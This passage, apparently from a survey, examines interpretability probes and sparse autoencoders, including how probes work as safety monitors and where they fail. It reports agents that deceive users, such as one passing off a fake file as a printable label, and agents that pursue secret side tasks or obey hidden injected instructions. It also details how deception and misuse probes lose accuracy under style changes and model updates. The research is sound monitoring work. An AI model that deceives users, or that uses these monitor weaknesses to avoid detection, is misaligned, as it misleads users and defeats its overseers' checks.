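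Elazar and colleagues tested six properties in BERT and found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and how much deleting that property hurt BERT's word prediction. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet deleting this information left BERT's word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. A probe could identify fine-grained parts of speech with 90% accuracy, and deleting those cut word prediction accuracy to 12%.

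The 12% figure overstates the importance of parts of speech. The procedure deleted 585 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting 585 random directions was enough to cut word-prediction accuracy to 56%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran the procedure on three of the properties. Random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of them, including fine-grained parts of speech.

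They then tried two more precise methods that delete only one direction for each of the 45 tags. Word prediction fell to 65% with one method and 71% with the other, while deleting 45 random directions left it at about 94%. So BERT's predictions do depend on parts of speech, but much less than the original figure suggests.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries. Excess deletion is a minor concern there because the original procedure removed only 36 directions and did no damage. But the information may have survived in a form that no linear classifier can detect. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so "unused" means unused from the tested layer onwards.

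A deletion can therefore fail by removing too little or too much. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, combine the two in one measure:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

Here C is completeness, which measures how thoroughly the intervention changes the target property, and S is selectivity, which measures how well it leaves other properties unchanged. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" to mean something else. An intervention that changes nothing has S = 1 and C = 0, so R = 0.

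Kumar and colleagues also ran a deletion test on their arithmetic patterns. A probe could decode 89% of the 1,620 combinations of quantity, layer, model and task. For the central quantities such as the carry, they removed the pattern's directions just before the model gave its answer. In 46% of 337 tests, this affected the correct answer's score noticeably more than removing random directions did. The patterns that belonged to a quantity affected the output about as often as the borrowed ones.

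In a higher-stakes example, *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on medical triage with 400 patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. The model's answers flagged only 65 of the hazardous cases (45%), but a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model knows about the hazards but fails to act on them, and they put the gap at 53 percentage points.

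The gap between the probe's AUROC and the model's detection rate is probably much smaller than reported. The reported detection rate came from a keyword search of the model's answers, and a better search raised it to 73%. Subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC also doesn't give a meaningful number, because only the detection rate depends on the threshold.

In this dataset, hazard also correlates with who wrote the message. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that could only tell the doctor's writing from the patients' would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual probe reached 0.982, so it must have picked up something besides authorship, but that may not have been the hazard alone.

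Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the model by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes its answer. They used the direction that separates the hazards the model had caught from those it had missed. The direction had some influence. At the strongest setting, it corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Setting 20 hazard-related SAE features to their typical values changed no answers. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated, but 20 features may have been too few, since their SAE had about 1,455 active on each token. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports the same pattern in Gemma on a task with numerical answers, where a linear readout succeeded but steering failed.

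### Taking a truth probe apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe whose direction affects the model's behaviour, and asked which SAE features are responsible for that effect. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to label each one "True" or "False" incorrectly. Under these instructions, the probe, designed by other researchers, separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing its whole direction from the activations at layer 20 flipped 18% of the answers.

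Tiwari and colleagues then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE for the same layer in two ways. The first ranking uses |w·dᵢ|, where w is the probe's weight vector and dᵢ is the direction of feature i, so a feature ranks high if its direction lines up with the probe's. The second uses the gradient, which estimates how much a tiny change in the feature would change the model's preference for "True" over "False".

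The two lists had little in common. The top 100 of each shared 12 features, where chance would give fewer than one, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. To see which features mattered, Tiwari and colleagues removed them from the activation:

h̃ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ

where h is the original activation, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and the sum runs over the features in the chosen set. Removing features near the top of both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. The figure was 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe, and 1% for random features.

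The 27% comes from removing 54 shared features. With 16 features in every set, the differences are smaller:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

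When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features flipped 12% of the answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Shared features still flipped more, but the gap is much narrower than 27% against 6%.

The ranking by |w·dᵢ| in the first row of the table ignores how strongly each feature activates. If one feature has w·d = 0.9 and an activation of 0.1, and another has w·d = 0.3 and an activation of 5, the first ranks higher but adds only 0.09 to the probe's score, while the second adds 1.5. Tiwari and colleagues found a set of 16 features that together accounted for the probe's score on real inputs. Removing them flipped more answers than removing any other set of 16 they tested. So the probe helps researchers find features that the model uses, as long as they don't rely on its weights alone.

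A model's answers can also change without becoming more honest. Removing the 16 shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues take the imbalance as a sign that the features push the model towards "True". They may be right, but the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so there were far more "True" answers to flip. The removal flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones.

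The SAE used for this check reconstructs activations with a normalised error of 0.21. Tiwari and colleagues subtracted features from the original activation, so the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct stayed in place and did no harm. But roughly a fifth of the activation belongs to no feature, so neither ranking covers it.

### Output confidence as a baseline

Someone who only wants to catch errors may not need to know which features the model uses, but should check whether a probe beats a simpler method. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested how well probes could predict which answers to 500 trivia questions were wrong, using seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. It compared the probes with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Calculating this confidence requires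 no training or access to the activations.

Confidence was a better predictor than the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The gap was widest for Pythia-6.9B, where confidence had an AUROC of 0.761 and the probe 0.660. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 0.752 and 0.671. The probe did slightly better in the two smallest models. If anything, these figures favor the probes, because Roy and colleagues reported the best result from five positions in the answer. They tested no models larger than these, so probes may do better on current ones.

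The probe's one clear advantage is that it can give a warning before the model has written anything, whereas confidence in an answer isn't available until the model has begun to write one. This early signal is weak, with an AUROC of 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.663 for Pythia-1.4B, but it could be enough to make the system look something up first.

Roy and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction, but this corrected none of the wrong answers at any strength. They took this as a sign that the direction may not cause the errors. This is rather weak evidence, because steering can't make a model produce a trivia answer it never learned. A direction could affect whether a model guesses or answers "I don't know" without correcting any wrong answers.

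### When a correlate is enough

Defenders of probes can accept nearly all of this, because a probe that finds dangerous cases is useful whether or not its direction affects the model's output. Basu and colleagues, whose attempts at correction mostly failed, suggest using their probe as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a human. Joshi and colleagues describe a wider movement towards "pragmatic interpretability", which judges methods by measurable results and doesn't require them to explain the model.

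This defence works for claims about prediction, because they don't depend on how the model works. For example, a hospital could say that, on messages like those in the test, the probe ranks hazardous messages above harmless ones, and that reviewing the highest-scoring tenth catches more hazards than reviewing a random tenth. To justify using the probe, the hospital should also show that it predicts hazards better than the model's own confidence does, or that it improves predictions when combined with that confidence.

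The defence doesn't extend to the claim that the model recognised a hazard and ignored it, or that it gave an answer because of the concept the probe detects. Those claims need an intervention like the ones Elazar and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues used. Even then, if changing a direction makes a chatbot refuse, Joshi and colleagues would allow only the claim that the direction affects refusal under the tested conditions, not that it is the mechanism of refusal or that changing it will work on new kinds of attack.

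Correlates also matter to people who care only about detection. Klein warns that a score used for monitoring can depend on an attribute such as gender while passing every accuracy check, so it may rank cases well overall but still treat one group worse. A correlate also helps only where the correlation holds. In a hospital where every message comes from a patient, the triage probe could not use the difference between doctors' and patients' writing. The real messages in the study contained only 12 hazards, too few to say how well the probe would do without that difference.

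## Probes as detectors when conditions change

A hospital that monitors messages with a triage probe has to decide how high a score must be before a doctor looks at the message. That threshold also has to keep working when the messages or the model differ from those in the study. A high AUROC on test data isn't enough to choose the threshold or to show that it will keep working.

### From a score to an alarm

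An operator turns a probe into a detector by picking a threshold, and the system raises an alarm whenever the probe's score reaches it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of dangerous inputs that do. Lowering the threshold tends to increase both, so the operator has to choose how many false alarms to accept for more detections. The two rates at the chosen threshold are the detector's operating point.

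AUROC doesn't measure how well a probe performs at any particular threshold. Suppose one probe scores 90% of dangerous inputs above every harmless input and the remaining 10% below every harmless input. A second probe scores every dangerous input above 90% of the harmless ones and below the rest. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches 90% of the dangerous inputs and the second catches none.

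Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, for signs that it would obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. One probe predicted this with an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give a false positive rate of 5%, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

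Part of the explanation is what counts as a case. The agent attempted each task up to ten times, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. If each safe attempt has a false positive rate of p and the alarms are independent, the rate over n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten attempts and 64% over twenty. Keeping it at 5% over ten attempts requires a threshold that only about 0.5% of single safe attempts reach. The AUROC of 0.922 is for ranking single attempts, which is an easier task. The threshold used in the test was also stricter than necessary, since it raised no false alarms. A lower threshold, meant for a 10% false-alarm rate, also raised none and caught four of the 38.

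Another probe in the same study had the opposite problem. Its threshold was set for a 10% false positive rate but produced 18.7% on the test cases. A threshold keeps its rate only if the operator sets it using enough harmless inputs, and if those inputs resemble the harmless ones that occur in use. By Gao's formula, an operator who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5% needs at least 59 independent harmless examples, or at least 299 for a rate of at most 1%.

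### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Researchers at Google DeepMind faced these choices when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from January 2026, describes their tests on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Detecting these requests is hard because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

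The usual alternative is to have a second language model read and classify every prompt, which can double the cost of running the system. A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, and the researchers estimate that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much.

They set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its errors on validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. They then tested the probes on data that was deliberately different from the training and validation data.

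The designs differ mainly in how they combine information from separate tokens. A simple linear probe averages the scores of all the tokens. If an attack's 100 tokens score 5 and the other 900,000 tokens in the prompt score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the attack. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. A MultiMax probe has several scoring units (heads) and adds up the highest token score from each. This prevents harmless tokens from diluting an attack, but a few misleading tokens among 900,000 harmless ones can cause a false alarm. The researchers' preferred design is a compromise that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest.

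The table gives error rates for four of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as the classifier. Multi-turn attacks start innocently and escalate over a conversation. For the disguised attacks, another model rewrote the request as part of a story.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed disguised attacks |
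|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Window probe (preferred) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.5% |

All four probes perform similarly on short attacks, but three do poorly on long prompts. The attention probe and the averaged linear probe miss most long attacks, while the MultiMax probe raises false alarms on most harmless long prompts. Only the window probe handles long prompts well, even though its training data contained none. When the attention probe was also trained on long prompts, it missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training became 22 times as expensive.

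The window probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with wide error bars, so the researchers are fair to describe their best probes as comparable to Flash on this measure. But the window probe missed about twice as many multi-turn and disguised attacks as Flash. A low weighted error can also hide a serious failure. The attention probe's weighted error was only 3.53%, although it missed 88% of long attacks.

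In the combined method, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When it passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, the error was lower than for either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were again wide.

These findings informed the misuse probes that Google added to user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates come from prepared test sets, so they may differ in live traffic. The researchers tested the probes only on users' inputs, not on the model's outputs.

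### Deception probes and writing style

Deception is harder to detect than a request for help with a cyberattack, because it depends on what the model believes as well as on the text. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model as it answered factual questions. Half the examples had a system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to answer honestly, and the other half had one to answer falsely. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

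Kumar then asked the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate, Shakespearean or sarcastic. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar attributes the drop to the original probes relying partly on surface differences between honest and false answers. The larger model follows style instructions more faithfully, which removes those differences.

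Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data seemed to fix the probes. On the other four styles, the AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that the collapse came entirely from narrow training data.

The results for the larger model don't fully support this, because the repaired probe read layer 34 while the original read layer 27. A probe at layer 34 scored 0.921 on the same four styles without styled training data. The change of layer therefore accounts for most of the improvement from 0.485, and the varied training data for the rest. But Kumar chose the new layer while training on the varied data, so the data may also have helped by guiding that choice.

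When the system prompt demanded a false answer, the model still gave the correct one in 29% to 41% of examples. The 4-billion-parameter model's probe separated these failed lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.998 for successful lies. So the probe detects the instruction to deceive, or the state that the instruction puts the model in, and not whether the model deceived anyone.

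Such a probe could still flag a model instructed to lie, but it may be much less useful against one that lies without instruction. On a dataset in which the model's answers contradict what it appears to believe, the 27-billion-parameter model's probe had an AUROC of 0.147, meaning it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

Cooney and Africa (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, also reported mixed results. In *Did you lie?*, they tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the lies, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But Cooney and Africa conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. A fair test needs models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and many of the models trained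 for this purpose didn't meet that requirement.

### Rare deception and false alarms

Agents sometimes deceive users without being told to. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and put them under pressure, for example with a broken file or a conflicting order from a manager. One agent had to forward a return label it couldn't open. It wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

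They also tested whether a probe could detect false claims like this one in the trajectories of Gemini agents. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's work on a task, divided into turns. They replayed the trajectories through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. The probe therefore can't use anything that Gemini represented internally but didn't write down. A language model judge supplied the labels, so the results measure the probe's agreement with that judge.

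The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 trajectories with false claims and 295 without. It detected all 37 at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 21 (56.8%) at 2% and seven (18.9%) at 1%. These figures are imprecise because the sample is small, and a 95% confidence interval for the 18.9% runs from about 9% to 34%.

Suppose a company applies this probe to 100,000 trajectories, of which 100 are deceptive. For simplicity, assume that each trajectory has only one turn to score and that the published detection rates still hold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe catches about 19 of the 100 deceptive trajectories and falsely flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones.

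| False positive rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 81 | 999 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 57 | 43 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 0 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

At every threshold, at least 97% of the alarms are false because the base rate of deception is only 0.1%. If 10,000 of the 100,000 trajectories were deceptive, the same probe at the 1% threshold would catch 1,890 of them and raise 900 false alarms, so 68% of its alarms would be correct. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases. In the test set, 11% of the trajectories contained false claims, far more than in the example.

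The probe is still much better than checking at random. The 1,018 trajectories flagged at the 1% threshold include 19 deceptive ones, while a random sample of that size would contain about one. Whether this is good enough depends on what happens after a trajectory is flagged. It might be practical to have a language model check all 1,018, but automatically stopping 999 honest agents might be too disruptive.

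Real trajectories would produce more false alarms, because the published false positive rate is per turn and the agents in the benchmark took 16 turns on average. The detection rate, however, is per trajectory. If the probe scored 16 turns and the false alarms were independent, about 15% of honest trajectories would trigger at least one, or roughly 14,800 in the example. False alarms probably cluster in particular trajectories, which would lower this number, but longer trajectories would raise it. The company would have to set its threshold per trajectory and measure the detection rate again.

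### When the model is updated

Developers often update a model after somebody has trained a probe on it. The update can make the probe worse at ranking inputs, or it can shift all the scores so that the old threshold is in the wrong place.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) mainly studied the ranking, which AUROC measures. Duan trained probes for four properties, including harmful requests and personal information, and left them unchanged while updating the two underlying models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of the tests. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, did so in 43% to 54%. Small drops in AUROC could still matter. For harmful requests, the median change in AUROC across all the updates was −0.024, but the median detection rate at a 1% false positive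 rate fell by ten percentage points.

A threshold can also fail when the ranking of inputs stays the same. If an update adds 2 to every score, the AUROC doesn't change, but many more harmless inputs reach the old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested 16 updates to public models, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 tests. They set each threshold for a false positive rate of 1% before the update. After the update, the rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by half or more in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

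This problem is easy to fix. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and used the resulting scores to set a new threshold. In the nine tests of their first phase, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This method requires no new labels, but an operator still needs examples of dangerous prompts to measure the new detection rate.

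Duan's repair adjusts the updated model's activations to resemble the old ones, and it succeeded in all 111 cases that needed it. Success meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or returning above 0.70, which is a lenient standard for a safety monitor. When Shire and Kim tried this kind of repair, the ranking remained good, but with one version of the method the false positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test. An operator who uses this kind of repair should therefore also reset the threshold.

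### Evidence that probes can transfer

Some probes have held up well under new conditions. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) gave models a list of eight noun–action pairs, followed by random text, and asked which action belonged to one of the nouns. A probe decoded the answer from the activations, and when it disagreed with the model's answer, that served as a warning that the model was wrong. The probe gave a better warning than the model's own confidence, whereas in the trivia tests described earlier, confidence was usually better.

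Ravulapalli and colleagues then kept the probe fixed and changed the vocabulary, the type of distracting text or the amount of it. Under each change, the probe still outperformed confidence in all six models, by 0.100 AUROC on average. When they made two changes at once, it did so in five of the six. These results are encouraging, but the task is artificial and has one-word answers. In the original conditions, the probe was also not clearly better than the spread of the model's probabilities over the possible answers, which is another simple measure.

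A lack of dangerous examples may be less of an obstacle than one would expect. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with only one to ten positive examples. For the five best probe designs, adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than using equal numbers of positives and negatives, raised the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate by 9.3 percentage points for spam emails and 3.4 points for dishonesty. But the benefit didn't clearly carry over to new conditions. When they tested the email probes on text messages, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the detection rate by 3.1 points. Spam is also a much simpler concept than the misbehaviour that safety researchers worry about.

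The strongest evidence for deception probes comes from *Telling FIBS*, a paper by the research organisation FAR.AI. Its researchers trained probes on about 163,000 varied transcripts, labelled for whether they contained a known falsehood, then tested the probes on agents with a secret side task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3.

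These probes appear to detect more than an instruction to deceive, because the harmless examples included steps that an agent took after it received the instruction but before it began its side task. In another test, two models with different hidden goals both denied having a goal that only one of them had, so only that model was lying. A probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995, although nothing in the text could have revealed the difference. Results varied across the eight models that the researchers trained or obtained for such tests, and the AUROC for one was only 0.63. The researchers argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal.

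False alarms could still limit the use of these probes. The researchers set the 1% thresholds on the test data itself, so the tests don't show whether a threshold chosen beforehand would keep false positives at 1%. The probes read the activations after a scripted question about the agent's behaviour. On one set of long tasks, general questions produced too many false positives, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. An operator who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect couldn't tailor the question this way.

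## What sparse autoencoders leave out

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a concept specified in advance, so it might reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for. That depends on whether the SAE learns a feature for that misbehaviour. It might not because it is too small, a limit that more computing power could relax, or because of how it encodes activations and what its training rewards.

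### Too few features

An SAE's L0 is the average number of features it activates at once. In the driving example, a limit of two features made the SAE drop the number that controlled the brakes.

A low limit can also distort the features that remain. Suppose sirens and flashing lights have perpendicular directions and usually occur together. If the SAE can use only one feature, a feature halfway between the two directions reconstructs the pair perfectly, while a feature for sirens alone misses the lights. But the halfway feature also activates when there is a siren and no light. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) concludes that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0 and learn incorrect features as a result. Raising the limit isn't a safe fix, because too high an L0 can also produce mixed features, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out.

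The dictionary is also finite, and part of it often goes unused. Gao and colleagues found that without countermeasures, up to 90% of an SAE's features stopped activating during training. With countermeasures, only 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature SAE did. Anthropic's largest SAE for its model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which only 12 million ever became active. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) notes that this SAE had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all.

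SAEs are most likely to miss rare concepts. Training minimises the average error, and missing a concept that appears in one text in a million adds almost nothing to that average. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, a few common and most rare. Each SAE had 3,200 features, enough to represent every direction. Two popular designs found 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all among the most common, and the best design found 43%.

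A bigger dictionary helps up to a point. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs of different sizes at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and fitted this curve to their fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × m^(−0.317)

where m is the number of features. The formula gives about 0.31 for 16,384 features and 0.22 for a million. Even an infinite dictionary would leave 0.186, although this last figure extrapolates far beyond any SAE that they measured.

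### An encoder that works in one pass

The encoder computes each feature's strength separately, by taking one weighted sum of the activation and applying ReLU. It therefore can't lower one feature's strength to account for the part of the activation that another feature already reconstructs.

Suppose a network represents three concepts in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. Any two of these directions have an overlap of −½. If the encoder's weights match the three directions, it gives the strengths in the middle column below. The last column gives the shortest list of non-negative strengths that rebuilds the activation exactly.

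| True strengths | Encoder's answer | Best sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.2, 0) |

The encoder gives the correct strength when one concept is present. When two are present, each lowers the other's sum by ½, so both come out at half strength. The activation still contains enough information to recover the correct strengths, and a slower method could do this by searching for the best code for each input.

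O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that no choice of weights solves this problem. Suppose there are N concepts, any two of which can occur together, and the activation has M numbers, where M < N. Let W be the N × N matrix that turns the concepts' true strengths into the encoder's sums before ReLU.

When concept 1 is present alone at strength 1, its sum must be 1, and every other sum must be zero or negative so that ReLU removes it. The same holds for concept 2. When both are present, the sums add, so the sum for concept 1 is 1 plus whatever concept 2 contributes. This total must still be 1, so concept 2 must contribute zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so no concept can contribute to another's sum. W must then be the identity matrix, which has rank N, meaning that it keeps N independent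 quantities apart. But everything in W passes through an activation of M numbers, so its rank is at most M, which is less than N. W therefore can't be the identity, and some combinations of concepts must come out wrong.

The paper calls the resulting loss the amortisation gap, because the encoder replaces a separate search for each input with one fixed calculation. The proof covers only the worst case and doesn't establish how large the errors are or how often they occur. An encoder could still get most ordinary inputs nearly right. The proof also doesn't apply to encoders with more layers.

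The gap may be large for realistic models. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. To recover the active concepts, a separate search for each input needs an activation of about 920 numbers, while a purely linear readout needs about 20,000. These estimates leave out constant factors, but a typical language model's activation has about 4,096 numbers, which would be enough for the search and far too few for the linear readout.

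### Shrinkage

A penalty on active features also lowers the strength of the features that stay active, as in the driving example. Newer designs mostly avoid this. A JumpReLU encoder, for example, gives each feature a threshold and leaves any strength above it unchanged.

It is less clear how much shrinkage remains. Engels and colleagues found that the activations rebuilt by Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, were about 10% shorter than the originals. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby found almost no shrinkage in the same collection, since the scaling factor that would most improve the copy was close to one. Both results can be true, because omitting part of an activation also shortens the copy. If an SAE copies part of an activation perfectly and omits a perpendicular part containing 19% of the squared length, the copy is 10% shorter, since 0.9² = 0.81, but stretching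 it would make it less accurate. The missing length may therefore come mostly from omitted concepts.

### When training finds the true concepts

The encoder in the table already had the right directions. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (ICLR 2026), Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask whether training would find them. They assume that the activation is a weighted sum of true concept directions, arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. They then derive an explicit formula for the best SAE, whose encoder weights are the true directions.

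Even this SAE generally fails to recover the true strengths. The last row of the table is their example of "feature vanishing", in which two of three concepts disappear. In another example, two concepts with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions and mostly cancel out. The SAE assigns them strengths of 0.2 and 0, so an unrelated concept with a strength of 0.5 looks like the most important one.

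The SAE causes only part of this loss. The strengths (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) produce the same activation because they differ by 0.3 in each direction, and equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. No method could tell from that activation which strengths produced it, and neither could the network's later layers if that activation were all they received. The encoder's error is the difference between (0.4, 0.2, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0).

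The formula also can't hold as generally as the paper claims. Cui and colleagues minimise only the reconstruction error, with no penalty on active features. In the three-concept example, an SAE with four features, pointing in two perpendicular directions and their opposites, rebuilds every activation exactly, while the formula's supposed optimum rebuilds the activation for (1, 1, 0) at only half its length. The four-feature SAE still supports their broader conclusion. Its reconstructions stay exact if all four features are rotated together, so the features need not match any of the three concepts.

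Cui and colleagues also prove that as concepts become extremely rare, the SAE recovers their strengths exactly, as in the first row of the table, because almost every input contains at most one concept. The proof requires that no two directions have a positive overlap. At most 2d directions can satisfy this in d dimensions, so the guarantee covers at most 1,536 concepts in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. It doesn't cover the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, whose neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31.

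Real activations are probably far from this extreme, since the GPT-2 SAE described earlier has about 65 active features per token. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) tested a related method on artificial data. The average correlation between recovered and true concepts was about 0.86 when one concept was active at a time and fell markedly as more became active.

### Perfect copies with the wrong features

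Even with the correct dictionary and no reconstruction error, an SAE may assign the wrong strengths to features, according to *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (Fumero, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper.

A sparse autoencoder can identify the wrong concepts even when its dictionary is correct. Suppose the dictionary contains four concepts in two dimensions, with directions at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and the activation is (1, 1). The concepts at 0 and 90 degrees reconstruct it exactly with a strength of 1 each. The concepts at 30 and 60 degrees also reconstruct it exactly, with strengths of about 0.73 each. Both answers have the same reconstruction error and the same number of active features, so neither measure can distinguish them. A penalty on total strength favors the second answer, because 1.46 is less than 2, even if the first pair of concepts was the one present.

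The workshop paper derives an upper and a lower limit on such errors. The upper limit depends on how much the features overlap and how many are active. The lower limit depends on how unstable the code is when it passes through the encoder and decoder. Adding a training term that makes the codes more consistent improved recovery on artificial and real data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a similar impossibility result, that two encoders can share a dictionary and meet the same error limit but choose different features for the same activation.

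The dictionary can also be wrong without causing any reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan proved that infinitely many SAEs can perfectly rebuild the part of an activation that lies along a single direction v. One way is to use two features that lean away from v on opposite sides, so that their parts perpendicular to v cancel. If each leans 80 degrees away, each needs a strength of about 2.9 to rebuild a component of size 1. Each feature on its own is then almost unrelated to v. Ablating one would also leave the other's perpendicular part uncancelled, adding an error nearly three times the size of the original component.

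### Circles and dense structure

A list of separate directions may not capture everything a network represents. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. An SAE can give each day its own feature, but a reader who sees seven separate labels won't learn that the model places Wednesday between Tuesday and Thursday.

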